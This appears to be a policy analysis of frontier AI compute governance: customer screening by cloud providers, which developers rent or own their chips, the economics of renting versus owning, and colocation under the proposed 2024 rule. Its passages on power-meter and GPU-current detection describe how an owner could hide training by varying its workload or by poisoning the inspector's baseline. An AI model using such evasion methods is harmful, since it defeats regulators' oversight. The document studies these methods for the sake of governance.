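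A developer could also use the providers one after the other, so Heim and colleagues want each provider to record a customer's rate of use as well as its total. If the developer rented all 50,000 chips from one provider and left after 45 days, its total would be below the threshold, but the provider could see from the rate that the developer had been on course to cross the threshold two weeks later.

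Seferis and Fist think providers could probably detect a training run split among them under certain conditions. There must be fewer than ten providers able to host frontier training, and each must identify its customers, record their operations and data traffic, and report large jobs to the other providers or a central body. The developer must also want to finish within about 18 months, because a sufficiently patient one could keep each part of the run small. No US rule now requires providers to identify customers or report large jobs.

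Sharing this information directly raises an antitrust concern because providers could use what they learn about their rivals' sales to divide up customers or keep prices high. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. They recommend similar guidance for computing, or protection in a statute. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Reporting to a central body would avoid most of the problem, since competitors would not see each other's data. Either approach would miss a developer that used a different shell company with each provider, unless the providers had traced the shell companies to the same owner.

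### When there is no provider

A developer that owns its machines controls the chips, the software and the records. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a separate and harder case because the owner could send a regulator false readings. Their method would then need chips with tamper-resistant sensors, signed data and protected monitoring software, or the regulator would have to install its own sensors.

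Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole facility. The meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they found, drastically varying the amount of work in each training step, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. The figures are promising, but they come from simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm of power use would also set off the alarm.

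In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), an inspector records the power pattern of the work that a GPU's owner has declared, and software then flags anything that looks different. In measurements from one H200, the software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training. But the owner could cheat by training during the inspector's recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level made the software miss one form of hidden training completely, without causing false alarms that would have revealed the fault. A cloud provider could largely avoid this by making the recordings itself before handing the machines to the customer.

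## Who rents and who owns the computers behind frontier models?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computers they use, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division mostly use computers owned by their own corporate groups. At the end of 2025, roughly half of the computing these five developers used had no outside provider that could have screened them. The distinction between renters and owners has since become less clear, as Anthropic is planning dedicated sites, Meta has started renting, and SpaceX now rents out chips to two of its competitors.

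### Developer by developer

The table combines the arrangements of late 2026 with Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing power each developer used in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, or H100e, which express any mixture of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. For example, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e because it performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that each true figure lies within the range given.

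| Developer | Millions of H100e used (90% range) | Who owns the chips | Who runs the buildings | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other clouds | The clouds | OpenAI pays the clouds |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google | Google | Google allocates chips internally |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google, SpaceX and other providers | Mostly the providers | Anthropic pays the providers |
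| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly Meta | Mostly Meta | Meta allocates its own chips and pays clouds for the rest |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly SpaceX | Mostly SpaceX | SpaceX allocates chips internally; Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX for others |
| Chinese laboratories | No estimate for each laboratory | Their own groups or clouds | Varies | Varies |

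A rented computer can reach its user through several companies. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its capacity from specialized AI clouds and then rents that capacity to its own customers. Microsoft knows who the customer is, but the specialized cloud may be better placed to measure what the chips are doing. Both would have counted as providers under the 2024 proposed rule, but a regulator might have needed information from both to understand a training run.

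Google trains its own models on its own chips, rents chips to Anthropic and, since October 2026, has had a contract to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. If Google gives those GPUs to DeepMind, some of DeepMind's work will run on an outside provider's hardware. If it rents them to cloud customers, it will be a reseller.

There is much less public information about the Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI groups together all chips sold to companies based in mainland China, including Huawei's chips and the weaker Nvidia and AMD models designed to comply with US export limits. It estimates smuggled chips separately and does not count what Chinese companies rent abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance run their own clouds, so they can train in-house as Google does, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that bought its own accelerators. Most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China, where an American screening rule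 would not apply.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

The developers disclose different information, so Epoch AI estimated each one's computing power differently. OpenAI published the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this capacity into a number of chips. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so one megawatt can run about 690 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so the same megawatt provides the equivalent of about 1,210 H100s.

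Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e). It assumed that OpenAI's providers added each generation of chips in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them. It checked the estimate against OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which implied 1.64 million H100e. The two methods use largely separate evidence, so their agreement makes the estimate fairly solid.

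The figure for Anthropic has weaker support. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small. Anthropic's reported 2025 cloud spending was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests an even smaller figure, but Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added much of its capacity late in the year. Evidence from individual sites supports a total of around a million H100e. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere.

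For Google and Meta, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the parent company bought, subtracts those it had probably not yet installed, and then estimates the laboratory's share. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were running. DeepMind's share of those could be between a third and two-thirds. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing serves the cloud business, but that half includes running DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Its AI laboratory probably used around half of those, while much of the rest ran the systems that select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

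SpaceX is the easiest case because it has disclosed how many chips it has at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its sites around Memphis, Tennessee. These sites provided about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented capacity. Its documentation gives a total of 635,000, slightly higher than the table's, because more of Colossus 2 may already have been running.

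Epoch AI uses "owner" loosely in these estimates. It mainly wants to know who controls the chips, so it can list a technology company as the owner of a site that outside investors partly own. Some of SpaceX's data centers have such investors, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will too.

### How much already has no outside provider

Epoch AI's central estimates for the five American developers add up to about 3.0 million H100 equivalents in-house and 3.1 million rented. Given the uncertainty about DeepMind alone, the in-house share could be anywhere from about 44 to 56 percent. These totals cover inference and experiments as well as final training runs, so the in-house share of frontier training could be higher or lower than half.

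A developer can move quickly from renting computers to owning them, as xAI did with its Grok models. In 2024 xAI, as SpaceX's AI division was then called, trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. By September of that year it had 100,000 accelerators running at Colossus 1, and it later trained Grok 4 on its own machines there. Oracle could have reported on the Grok 2 run, but Grok 4 had no outside provider that could report on it. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), gives Colossus 2 as the training site for Grok 5. For its own sites, xAI used the same Nvidia chips that cloud companies were buying.

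The rented half matters for screening because much of it goes to developing models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). But all five developers are American, so the 2024 proposed rule would have exempted their rented computing too. A screening duty that covered domestic customers could have reached about half of the computing the five developers used.

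According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five probably account for less than half of the world's AI computing, while Google alone owns about a quarter. The computing outside the five runs recommendation systems, smaller laboratories' models and many other things. A smaller developer may have no realistic way to own a frontier-sized cluster, so screening could still catch a newcomer even if the largest companies all trained in-house.

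### Leaving the hyperscalers but still renting

Some frontier developers are moving work away from Amazon, Microsoft and Google without buying machines. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* that Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale, a specialized AI cloud, $45 billion over six years for capacity at a planned campus in West Virginia. The two companies have since discussed another deal of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group* reports that Anthropic has also signed a six-year, $13.7 billion contract with Rum Group, a company with roots in social media.

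The first Nscale deal and the Rum Group deal would each be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4, which needed the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s for five months, provided that enough of the chips were well connected. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta's 2025 cloud contracts, the first Nscale deal would pay for about 640,000 H100e and the Rum Group deal for about 195,000. At prices 30 percent higher, closer to those of 2026, they would pay for about 490,000 and 150,000.

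A developer that leaves the hyperscalers for a specialized AI cloud still rents from an IaaS provider, so an outside company could still screen it, unlike a developer that owns its computers. A rule written only for the hyperscalers would not cover specialized clouds, but the 2024 proposed rule was not limited to hyperscalers.

The spread of contracts makes it harder to detect a training run split among providers. Seferis and Fist thought detection was feasible if fewer than ten providers could host frontier training. Anthropic alone has signed, or reportedly signed, contracts with at least eight: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda and Rum Group. Oracle rents to OpenAI, and Nebius to Meta, which makes ten. Some of these may be unable to host a frontier run, and some may not survive. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with the specialized clouds, predicted in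 October 2026 that many of them would fail or merge because lenders had stopped financing them.

Meta's contracts show that a developer with its own data centers can also become a large cloud customer. Since late 2025, Meta has agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion, Google $10 billion and Nebius $3 billion, and reportedly Oracle another $20 billion, all over several years. Epoch AI estimates that little of this capacity was running by the end of 2025, perhaps 91,000 H100 equivalents and possibly none. As it comes into use, outside providers will supply a larger share of Meta's computing.

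SpaceX has moved in the opposite direction, from using computers to also renting them out. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google will pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, and Reflection AI, a smaller laboratory, pays $150 million a month. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX still had about 1.1 million H100e for its own AI work in mid-2026, before the Google contract began. Customer screening can therefore cover a customer's training run on SpaceX's computers but not SpaceX's own, even when both take place at Colossus 2.

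SpaceX might find it hard to refuse its biggest customer. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that one unnamed customer provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5.0 billion. Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. CoreWeave got 72 percent of its 2025 revenue from one buyer, probably Microsoft. Heim and colleagues worried that hyperscalers might protect the laboratories they had invested in. A provider that needs one customer's payments to repay its lenders has a similar reason to overlook problems with that customer.

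### Anthropic's plan for dedicated sites

Anthropic also wants to depend less on cloud companies, partly because its main suppliers compete with it and can learn about its business from the computing it buys. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes its plan, which it calls Anthropic Direct, as setting up its own data centers, but Anthropic intends to lease most of what is in them.

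The plan became concrete in November 2025, when Anthropic committed $50 billion to a project with the data center company Fluidstack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described it as the first major build-out Anthropic had undertaken without going through a cloud company. The first Anthropic Direct facility opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

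Other companies will own many of the later buildings. In August, the Australian asset manager Macquarie announced that it would set up a company, Theseus Infrastructure, with Anthropic and GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund (Macquarie, 2026). Theseus will develop, operate and lease data centers built for Anthropic. Macquarie and GIC will provide the money and own the sites, and Anthropic will pay rent (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Anthropic has also signed a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky.

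One company can own the chips and another the building. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. Anthropic has also arranged to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026), but that commitment depends on financing and other conditions.

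Anthropic's accounts show that it owned little when it filed to go public. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. That total is not limited to Anthropic Direct, but it shows that Anthropic can get dedicated capacity without paying for construction itself.

This arrangement splits information that a single cloud provider would normally have. The building's owner knows how much power the site can supply, the chip lessor knows how many accelerators it has leased out, and the operator sees the machines every day. The operator is the most like a cloud provider, but it works on Anthropic's behalf, and it is uncertain whether the law would treat any of these companies as a cloud provider.

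Anthropic will probably keep getting most of its computing through ordinary rental for some time. Its commitments of all kinds totaled about $895.4 billion in November 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $213.8 billion of this can be canceled or depends on conditions such as a supplier finding financing. OpenAI has reportedly considered investing in its own computers too, but its known capacity still comes from clouds.

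Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term rentals, which cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with its dedicated sites. Cape Fear Advisors expects it to replace the SpaceX contracts first. Those contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. Anthropic would then replace computers rented from a company that is clearly an IaaS provider with leased chips in dedicated buildings, where a screening duty might not apply.

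## Could new hardware make owning cheaper than renting?

In theory, owning is already cheaper than renting for a developer that can keep tens of thousands of accelerators busy for several years. New hardware could widen the gap if it cost less or stayed useful longer, but cloud companies can usually buy the same hardware and lower their rental prices. Google's chips have the strongest record of training frontier models among the alternatives to GPUs, and developers can now get them without renting from Google's cloud.

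### The cost of an hour

An owner pays for its machines whether or not it uses them, but most of the electricity bill comes from the hours when they are working. The cost of each hour of use is:

owned cost per chip-hour = (K·a + F) / (8,760·u) + p·w

K is the capital cost per chip, including its share of the network and the building. The factor a turns that sum into equal yearly payments, as a mortgage does, and F is yearly upkeep. A year has 8,760 hours, and u is the share of them in which the chip does useful work. Electricity costs p per kilowatt-hour, and the chip and its supporting equipment draw w kilowatts. With an interest rate of i and a life of n years, the payment factor is:

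a = i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

At 6 percent over five years, a is 0.237, so each $1,000 of equipment costs $237 a year.

The GB300, a current Nvidia system, has 72 GPUs in each rack. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, which draws on purchase orders, puts the cost of a rack at about $5.7 million installed, or $79,000 per GPU. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Each GPU needs 2.12 kilowatts in all, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, so Huang's figure comes to $106,000 per GPU. Subtracting the $79,000 for the installed rack leaves roughly $27,000 per GPU for the building and its power equipment.

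The building will outlast the chips, so it needs its own payment factor. Epoch AI uses 0.13 in its cost model of a one-gigawatt data center. The GPU's share of the rack then costs about $18,755 a year, and its share of the building $3,510. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the operating costs of such a site at $0.9 billion a year. About two-thirds of that is electricity, which leaves roughly $650 per GPU for repairs, staff and other upkeep. At 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US industrial price in June 2026, electricity costs 19 cents an hour. If the GPU works 90 percent of the time, the total is:

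($18,755 + $3,510 + $650) / (8,760 × 0.9) + $0.19 ≈ $3.10 per hour

The largest buyers pay less. SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler can own a GB300 GPU for $2.31 an hour. For the older GB200, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.86, close to the figure of about $2.03 implied by Epoch AI's separate model.

### How much use justifies buying

A renter that pays R for each hour of use should consider buying when the owned cost falls below R. Solving for u gives the break-even utilization:

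u = (K·a + F) / (8,760 × (R − p·w))

SemiAnalysis lists a retail rent of $5.00 an hour for the GB300. At that rent, buying breaks even at 54 percent utilization, or about six and a half months of continuous use a year. Rents without a long commitment are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median list price of $9.32 an hour in early November 2026 for the B300, a GPU of the same generation. At that price, three and a half months of use a year would justify buying.

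A developer that wants only one training run should rent. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 40,000 GB300 GPUs for five months. Renting them at $5.00 an hour each would cost about $730 million, while buying them, with their share of a building, would cost $4.2 billion. If the developer had no other work for the GPUs, it would use them for only 8 percent of their five-year life.

Frontier developers can rarely rent by the hour on that scale. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes AI laboratories instead signing four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 GPUs, or more. Such large contracts are often "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer pays even if the machines sit idle. An idle chip then wastes money whether it is rented or owned, so utilization hardly affects the choice between renting and owning.

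For these customers, the better comparison is between a long contract and long-term ownership. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the rent for a GB300 GPU on a six-year fixed contract at about $4.00 an hour. Owning one for six years and using it full-time would cost roughly a third less, at about $2.50 an hour with a 6 percent loan for the rack or $2.74 with a 10 percent loan.

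Some of that saving would disappear. Besides the cloud company's profit, the rent covers spare machines, engineers who know how to run a large cluster, and the risk that the chips lose their value early. A developer that has never run its own data center would have to pay for these itself, and would probably make expensive mistakes at first.

### What new hardware would have to change

The table changes one thing at a time in the five-year example.

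| Change | Owned cost per hour at 90% use | Break-even use at $5.00 rent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.10 | 54% |
| Rack costs half as much | $1.91 | 32% |
| Rack lasts seven years | $2.52 | 43% |
| Rack lasts three years | $4.47 | 80% |
| GPU needs half the power, same building | $3.00 | 53% |
| GPU needs half the power, building costs half as much | $2.78 | 49% |
| No cooling equipment | $3.02 | 53% |
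| Rack loan at 10 percent interest | $3.37 | 59% |

Purchase price and useful life matter most. Useful life has a large effect in Epoch AI's model too, where a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity is only about 6 percent of the cost in the example, so even free power would change few decisions about whether to own or rent. A more efficient chip saves more on the building than on electricity, because it needs fewer transformers and backup generators.

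Cooling costs less than people often assume. A Morgan Stanley estimate reported by TechRadar puts the liquid-cooling hardware in a GB300 rack at $49,860, or about $700 per GPU. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the investment bank Bernstein puts all cooling at about 4 percent of a data center's cost. Removing that whole 4 percent, as in the table's "no cooling" row, saves 8 cents an hour.

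Memory is a more promising target. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator, makes up 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports that memory of all kinds makes up about a quarter of the cost of Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin. If a new design could cut the price of the GB300 rack by a quarter by using less memory, the cost of owning would fall to about $2.51 an hour. Some designs keep data on the processor itself, but that takes a lot of expensive silicon.

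A better chip can also cost much more. Morgan Stanley expects the largest cloud companies to pay around $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, against about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Zafar reports a higher estimate in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. But NVIDIA says the new system can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as the previous generation. If so, the racks for a given training run would cost about half as much, even at nearly twice the price per rack.

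Cloud companies will buy Vera Rubin racks too, and competition should eventually pass much of the saving on to their customers. A new chip favors owning only if it helps developers that own their hardware more than it helps cloud companies. A chip designed around one developer's models could do this, because a cloud company would hesitate to buy a chip when it might not find another customer for it after that developer left. New machines could also favor owning if they were so reliable that a developer could run them without a cloud company's expertise.

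### How quickly chips lose their value

Rapid progress in chips favors renting, because a customer on a one-year contract can move to better machines while an owner still pays for the old ones. Nishball and colleagues modeled a one-year GB300 contract starting at $6.75 an hour. From that price, rents would have to fall by about half every year for five successive one-year contracts to cost less than owning the GPU and using it full-time. If rents started at $4.00 an hour, a fall of about a fifth each year would be enough.

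Recent prices have been hard to predict. The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, because demand outran the supply of new chips. Many people had expected rents for this older chip to fall as the GB200 and GB300 arrived. Anyone who had bought H100s and written them off over three years would have found them worth more than expected.

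By late November 2026, the GPU rental market seemed to be weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for recent Nvidia chips from $15.50 to about $11. But on November 30, Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents had risen over the year. These reports are compatible because a few weeks of decline need not cancel a year's increase. Published prices also tend to lag behind private contracts, so the indexes may not yet show the full fall.

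Excess supply makes renting more attractive to new customers, but it also makes machines cheaper to buy. Customers with existing commitments have fewer options, and some AI start-ups are quietly trying to sublet servers they have rented, according to brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. A start-up that succeeds becomes a reseller, so a screening rule would have to cover it as well as the original cloud company.

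A large developer has some protection against obsolescence because it can move older chips from training to inference. A cluster too slow for the next frontier run can still serve users for years. A small laboratory without many users can't reuse its chips this way, so it has more reason to rent.

### Google's chips and other custom designs

Google trains its Gemini models on tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators it designed itself. It has also entered them in MLPerf, a set of industry tests that measure how long different systems take to train the same models. The makers run the tests themselves under common rules and review each other's results. The tests don't measure what an owner would pay, so they can't show whether a TPU is cheaper to own than a GPU.

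For years, outside developers could use TPUs only by renting them from Google's cloud. Epoch AI assigned all TPUs to Google in its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, but noted in April 2026 that Broadcom planned to sell some to outside customers such as Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic's five-year lease from a separate financing company covers more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which will run in buildings outside Google's cloud.

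Lenders have committed $34.5 billion for those TPUs. The five data center projects for the same expansion have raised $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts. Together, the debt comes to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, not far below Huang's upper figure of $50 billion. The comparison is crude because the debt may not cover the whole cost, but TPUs do not look dramatically cheaper per gigawatt. A large cost advantage would therefore have to come from doing more training with each gigawatt.

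Amazon's Trainium chips also have a frontier customer in Anthropic, which rents them from Amazon's cloud for training and inference. OpenAI is developing its own chip, Jalapeño, and has been in talks to install it in a data center owned by the energy company SB Energy, according to The Information. OpenAI has not announced a frontier model trained on the chip. If OpenAI bought the chips and put them in another company's building, it would own its accelerators on a large scale for the first time, without owning a data center.

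There are few independent measurements of either chip. A developer's decision to train a frontier model on a chip shows that the chip works, but not that it is cheap, because the maker may have given the developer a discount or an investment.

### Giant chips, light and artificial neurons

The American company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Data can move across the wafer much faster than between separate chips. In 2023 Cerebras used 16 of its machines to train a family of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Training the largest took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

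The best independent evidence for Cerebras is about inference. In 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured more than 2,500 tokens (word fragments) per second from a large Meta model on Cerebras machines, compared with about 1,000 on Nvidia's latest GPUs. This result does not show that training would be cheaper. Cerebras both sells its machines and rents them out through its own cloud. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use up to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity, mainly to answer users faster.

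Photonic chips calculate with light instead of electric currents. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the company Lightmatter described a photonic processor that ran existing models for recognizing images, processing text and playing video games. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 is rated at about 1.4 trillion per watt. The comparison is inexact because the two chips use different number formats, but it gives no sign that photonic chips would make training cheaper soon. Lightmatter has since concentrated on optical links between ordinary chips.

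Analog chips store a model's weights as physical properties of memory cells, such as electrical resistance, and calculate by passing currents through the cells. IBM reported in 2023 that one such chip reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt on speech recognition. The model had been trained on conventional hardware. Training on the chip itself would be much harder, because training requires a huge number of tiny changes to the weights, and analog memory cells are difficult to adjust precisely.

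Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells by exchanging brief pulses and staying mostly idle between them. Intel delivered its largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024 for research. The German companies Q.ANT and SpiNNcloud sell photonic and neuromorphic machines, respectively, and both have research centers among their customers. No photonic, analog or neuromorphic machine is publicly known to have trained a model near the frontier.

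Makers of new AI hardware mostly advertise lower energy use, but that alone would do little to reduce the cost of owning a large training cluster. If a photonic chip had the same price as a GB300 GPU and did the same work with half the power, owning it would cost between 3 and 10 percent less, depending on how much it saved on the building. The chip would also have to be much cheaper to make or last much longer to change who owns frontier computing.

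### When only the maker rents it out

New hardware could also push developers back toward renting. A young chip company may offer its chips only through its own cloud, where its engineers can fix faults and customers don't have to learn to run unfamiliar machines. Groq, an American start-up whose chips run trained models quickly, largely stopped selling hardware in 2024 to focus on its cloud service.

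If a design like this became the cheapest way to train frontier models, developers would all have to rent from one company. That would make customer screening much easier, because the maker would know every customer and nobody could split a training run among several providers of the same chip. A screening rule would still have to cover the maker, and the 2024 proposed rule would not have covered a foreign company that rented out its own machines. The maker could also keep the chip for its own models, leaving no customers to screen.

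A maker that offers its machines only through its own cloud may not do so forever. Google eventually began supplying TPUs outside its cloud when it had a customer as large as Anthropic. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and now offers racks of Groq chips to run alongside its Vera Rubin systems. These are only two cases, and the Groq racks are for inference, but they suggest that a maker will sell or lease its machines once enough large buyers want them.

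### Reasons other than price

A developer in a hurry may pay more to rent machines that are ready. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but slow for an AI company. Renting is quicker only if a provider has spare capacity. In March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had already booked all capacity due to come online until August or September.

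Access to power can matter more than chip prices. A suitable site needs a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment, which can take years to obtain, so companies that already have them can charge customers for the time this saves. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's TPU expansion uses five sites with several developers. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) reports that the need for high-density power and liquid cooling is pushing some firms to use colocation instead of building their own data centers.

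For a small developer, a higher interest rate is only part of the difficulty of financing a cluster. CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent on a loan for a cluster that Meta had committed to pay for, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 10 percent. In the five-year example, that difference adds only about 27 cents an hour. But lenders often refuse to finance a cluster unless a company with strong credit has promised to pay for it, and even then they typically lend only 70 to 80 percent of the cluster's value.

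Suppliers can reduce this obstacle by guaranteeing debt. Investors in Anthropic's TPUs accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom guaranteed, but wanted 8.5 percent on a smaller part that it did not guarantee. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier laboratories in this way by the end of 2028. If they succeed, a developer could get dedicated machines without having the money to buy them.

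Nvidia's guarantees could have the opposite effect. Nvidia promises specialized AI clouds a minimum income from their GPUs, typically for six years, in return for a share of any income above that. This lets the clouds borrow without a five-year contract from a hyperscaler and rent to smaller customers for a year or less. Developers that can't get a loan would have more places to rent, and a screening rule would have to cover more providers.

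Some developers, such as Anthropic, also want privacy from suppliers that compete with them. Screening would add a little to this concern, but the paperwork would cost very little compared with a contract worth billions, so screening would probably not persuade an honest developer to buy its own machines.

A developer might choose to own its hardware, even at twice the market rent, if it expected a cloud company to refuse or report it. For a run the size of Grok 4's, it would still need about $4.2 billion, a company willing to sell it 40,000 GPUs, and 85 megawatts of power.

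## Do colocation, wholesale leases and build-to-suit data centers count as cloud services?

Plain colocation, wholesale leases and build-to-suit data centers probably do not count as cloud services under the 2024 proposed rule. A developer that buys its own accelerators may still rent the building that houses them. The landlord then supplies space, power and cooling, but the proposed definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is about computing. Deals in which one company owns the chips, another runs them and a third owns the building are harder to classify, and frontier developers are signing more of them.

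### Who owns, runs and can switch off the chips

The table runs from arrangements where a cloud company does almost everything, at the top, to those where the developer does, at the bottom. The colocation and lease rows assume that the tenant is the AI developer, but the tenant is often a cloud company that then rents out its own computing.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who runs the machines | Who can switch them off | IaaS under the 2024 proposal? |
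|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, remotely | Yes |
| Dedicated servers | Cloud company | Cloud company, but the customer controls the software | Cloud company, remotely | Yes, by name |
| Whole cluster from a specialized AI cloud | The cloud or its lenders' vehicle | The cloud | The cloud, remotely | Almost certainly |
| Chips leased from a financing company | Financing company | Developer or its contractor | Developer; the lessor only by repossessing them | Unclear, probably not |
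| Managed colocation | Developer | Landlord's technicians, for the developer | Developer or landlord | Unclear |
| Plain colocation | Developer | Developer | Developer; landlord by cutting the power | Probably not |
| Wholesale lease | Developer | Developer | Developer; landlord if it runs the electrical equipment | Very probably not |
| Build-to-suit | Developer | Developer | Developer; landlord if it runs the electrical equipment | Very probably not |
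| Full ownership | Developer | Developer | Developer | No |

Engineers tend to classify these arrangements by who repairs the machines. Herrin (2021), writing to a mailing list for network engineers, explained that a bare-metal customer leases physical machines and manages all the software, while the provider handles broken hardware. A colocation customer leases space and brings its own machines. *Structure of the Internet Infrastructure*, an older description of the hosting business, also distinguishes them financially, since a customer that leases a server from a hosting company never pays to replace it and can move to a newer one.

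By both tests, a laboratory with a five-year lease on 40,000 accelerators looks more like an owner than a cloud customer. Its own staff or contractors replace broken chips, and it keeps paying even if much better ones come out in the second year.

The arrangements in the table also differ in how the provider can switch machines off. A cloud company can suspend an account remotely. A colocation landlord usually can't log in to its tenant's machines, but it can cut their power by opening a circuit breaker. Under some wholesale leases the tenant runs the electrical rooms too, so the landlord would have to enter the building or ask the utility for help.

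### How far the definition stretches

Under the definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed, an IaaS product must provide computing on which customers run their own software. It must also be "offered to a consumer", who "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware".

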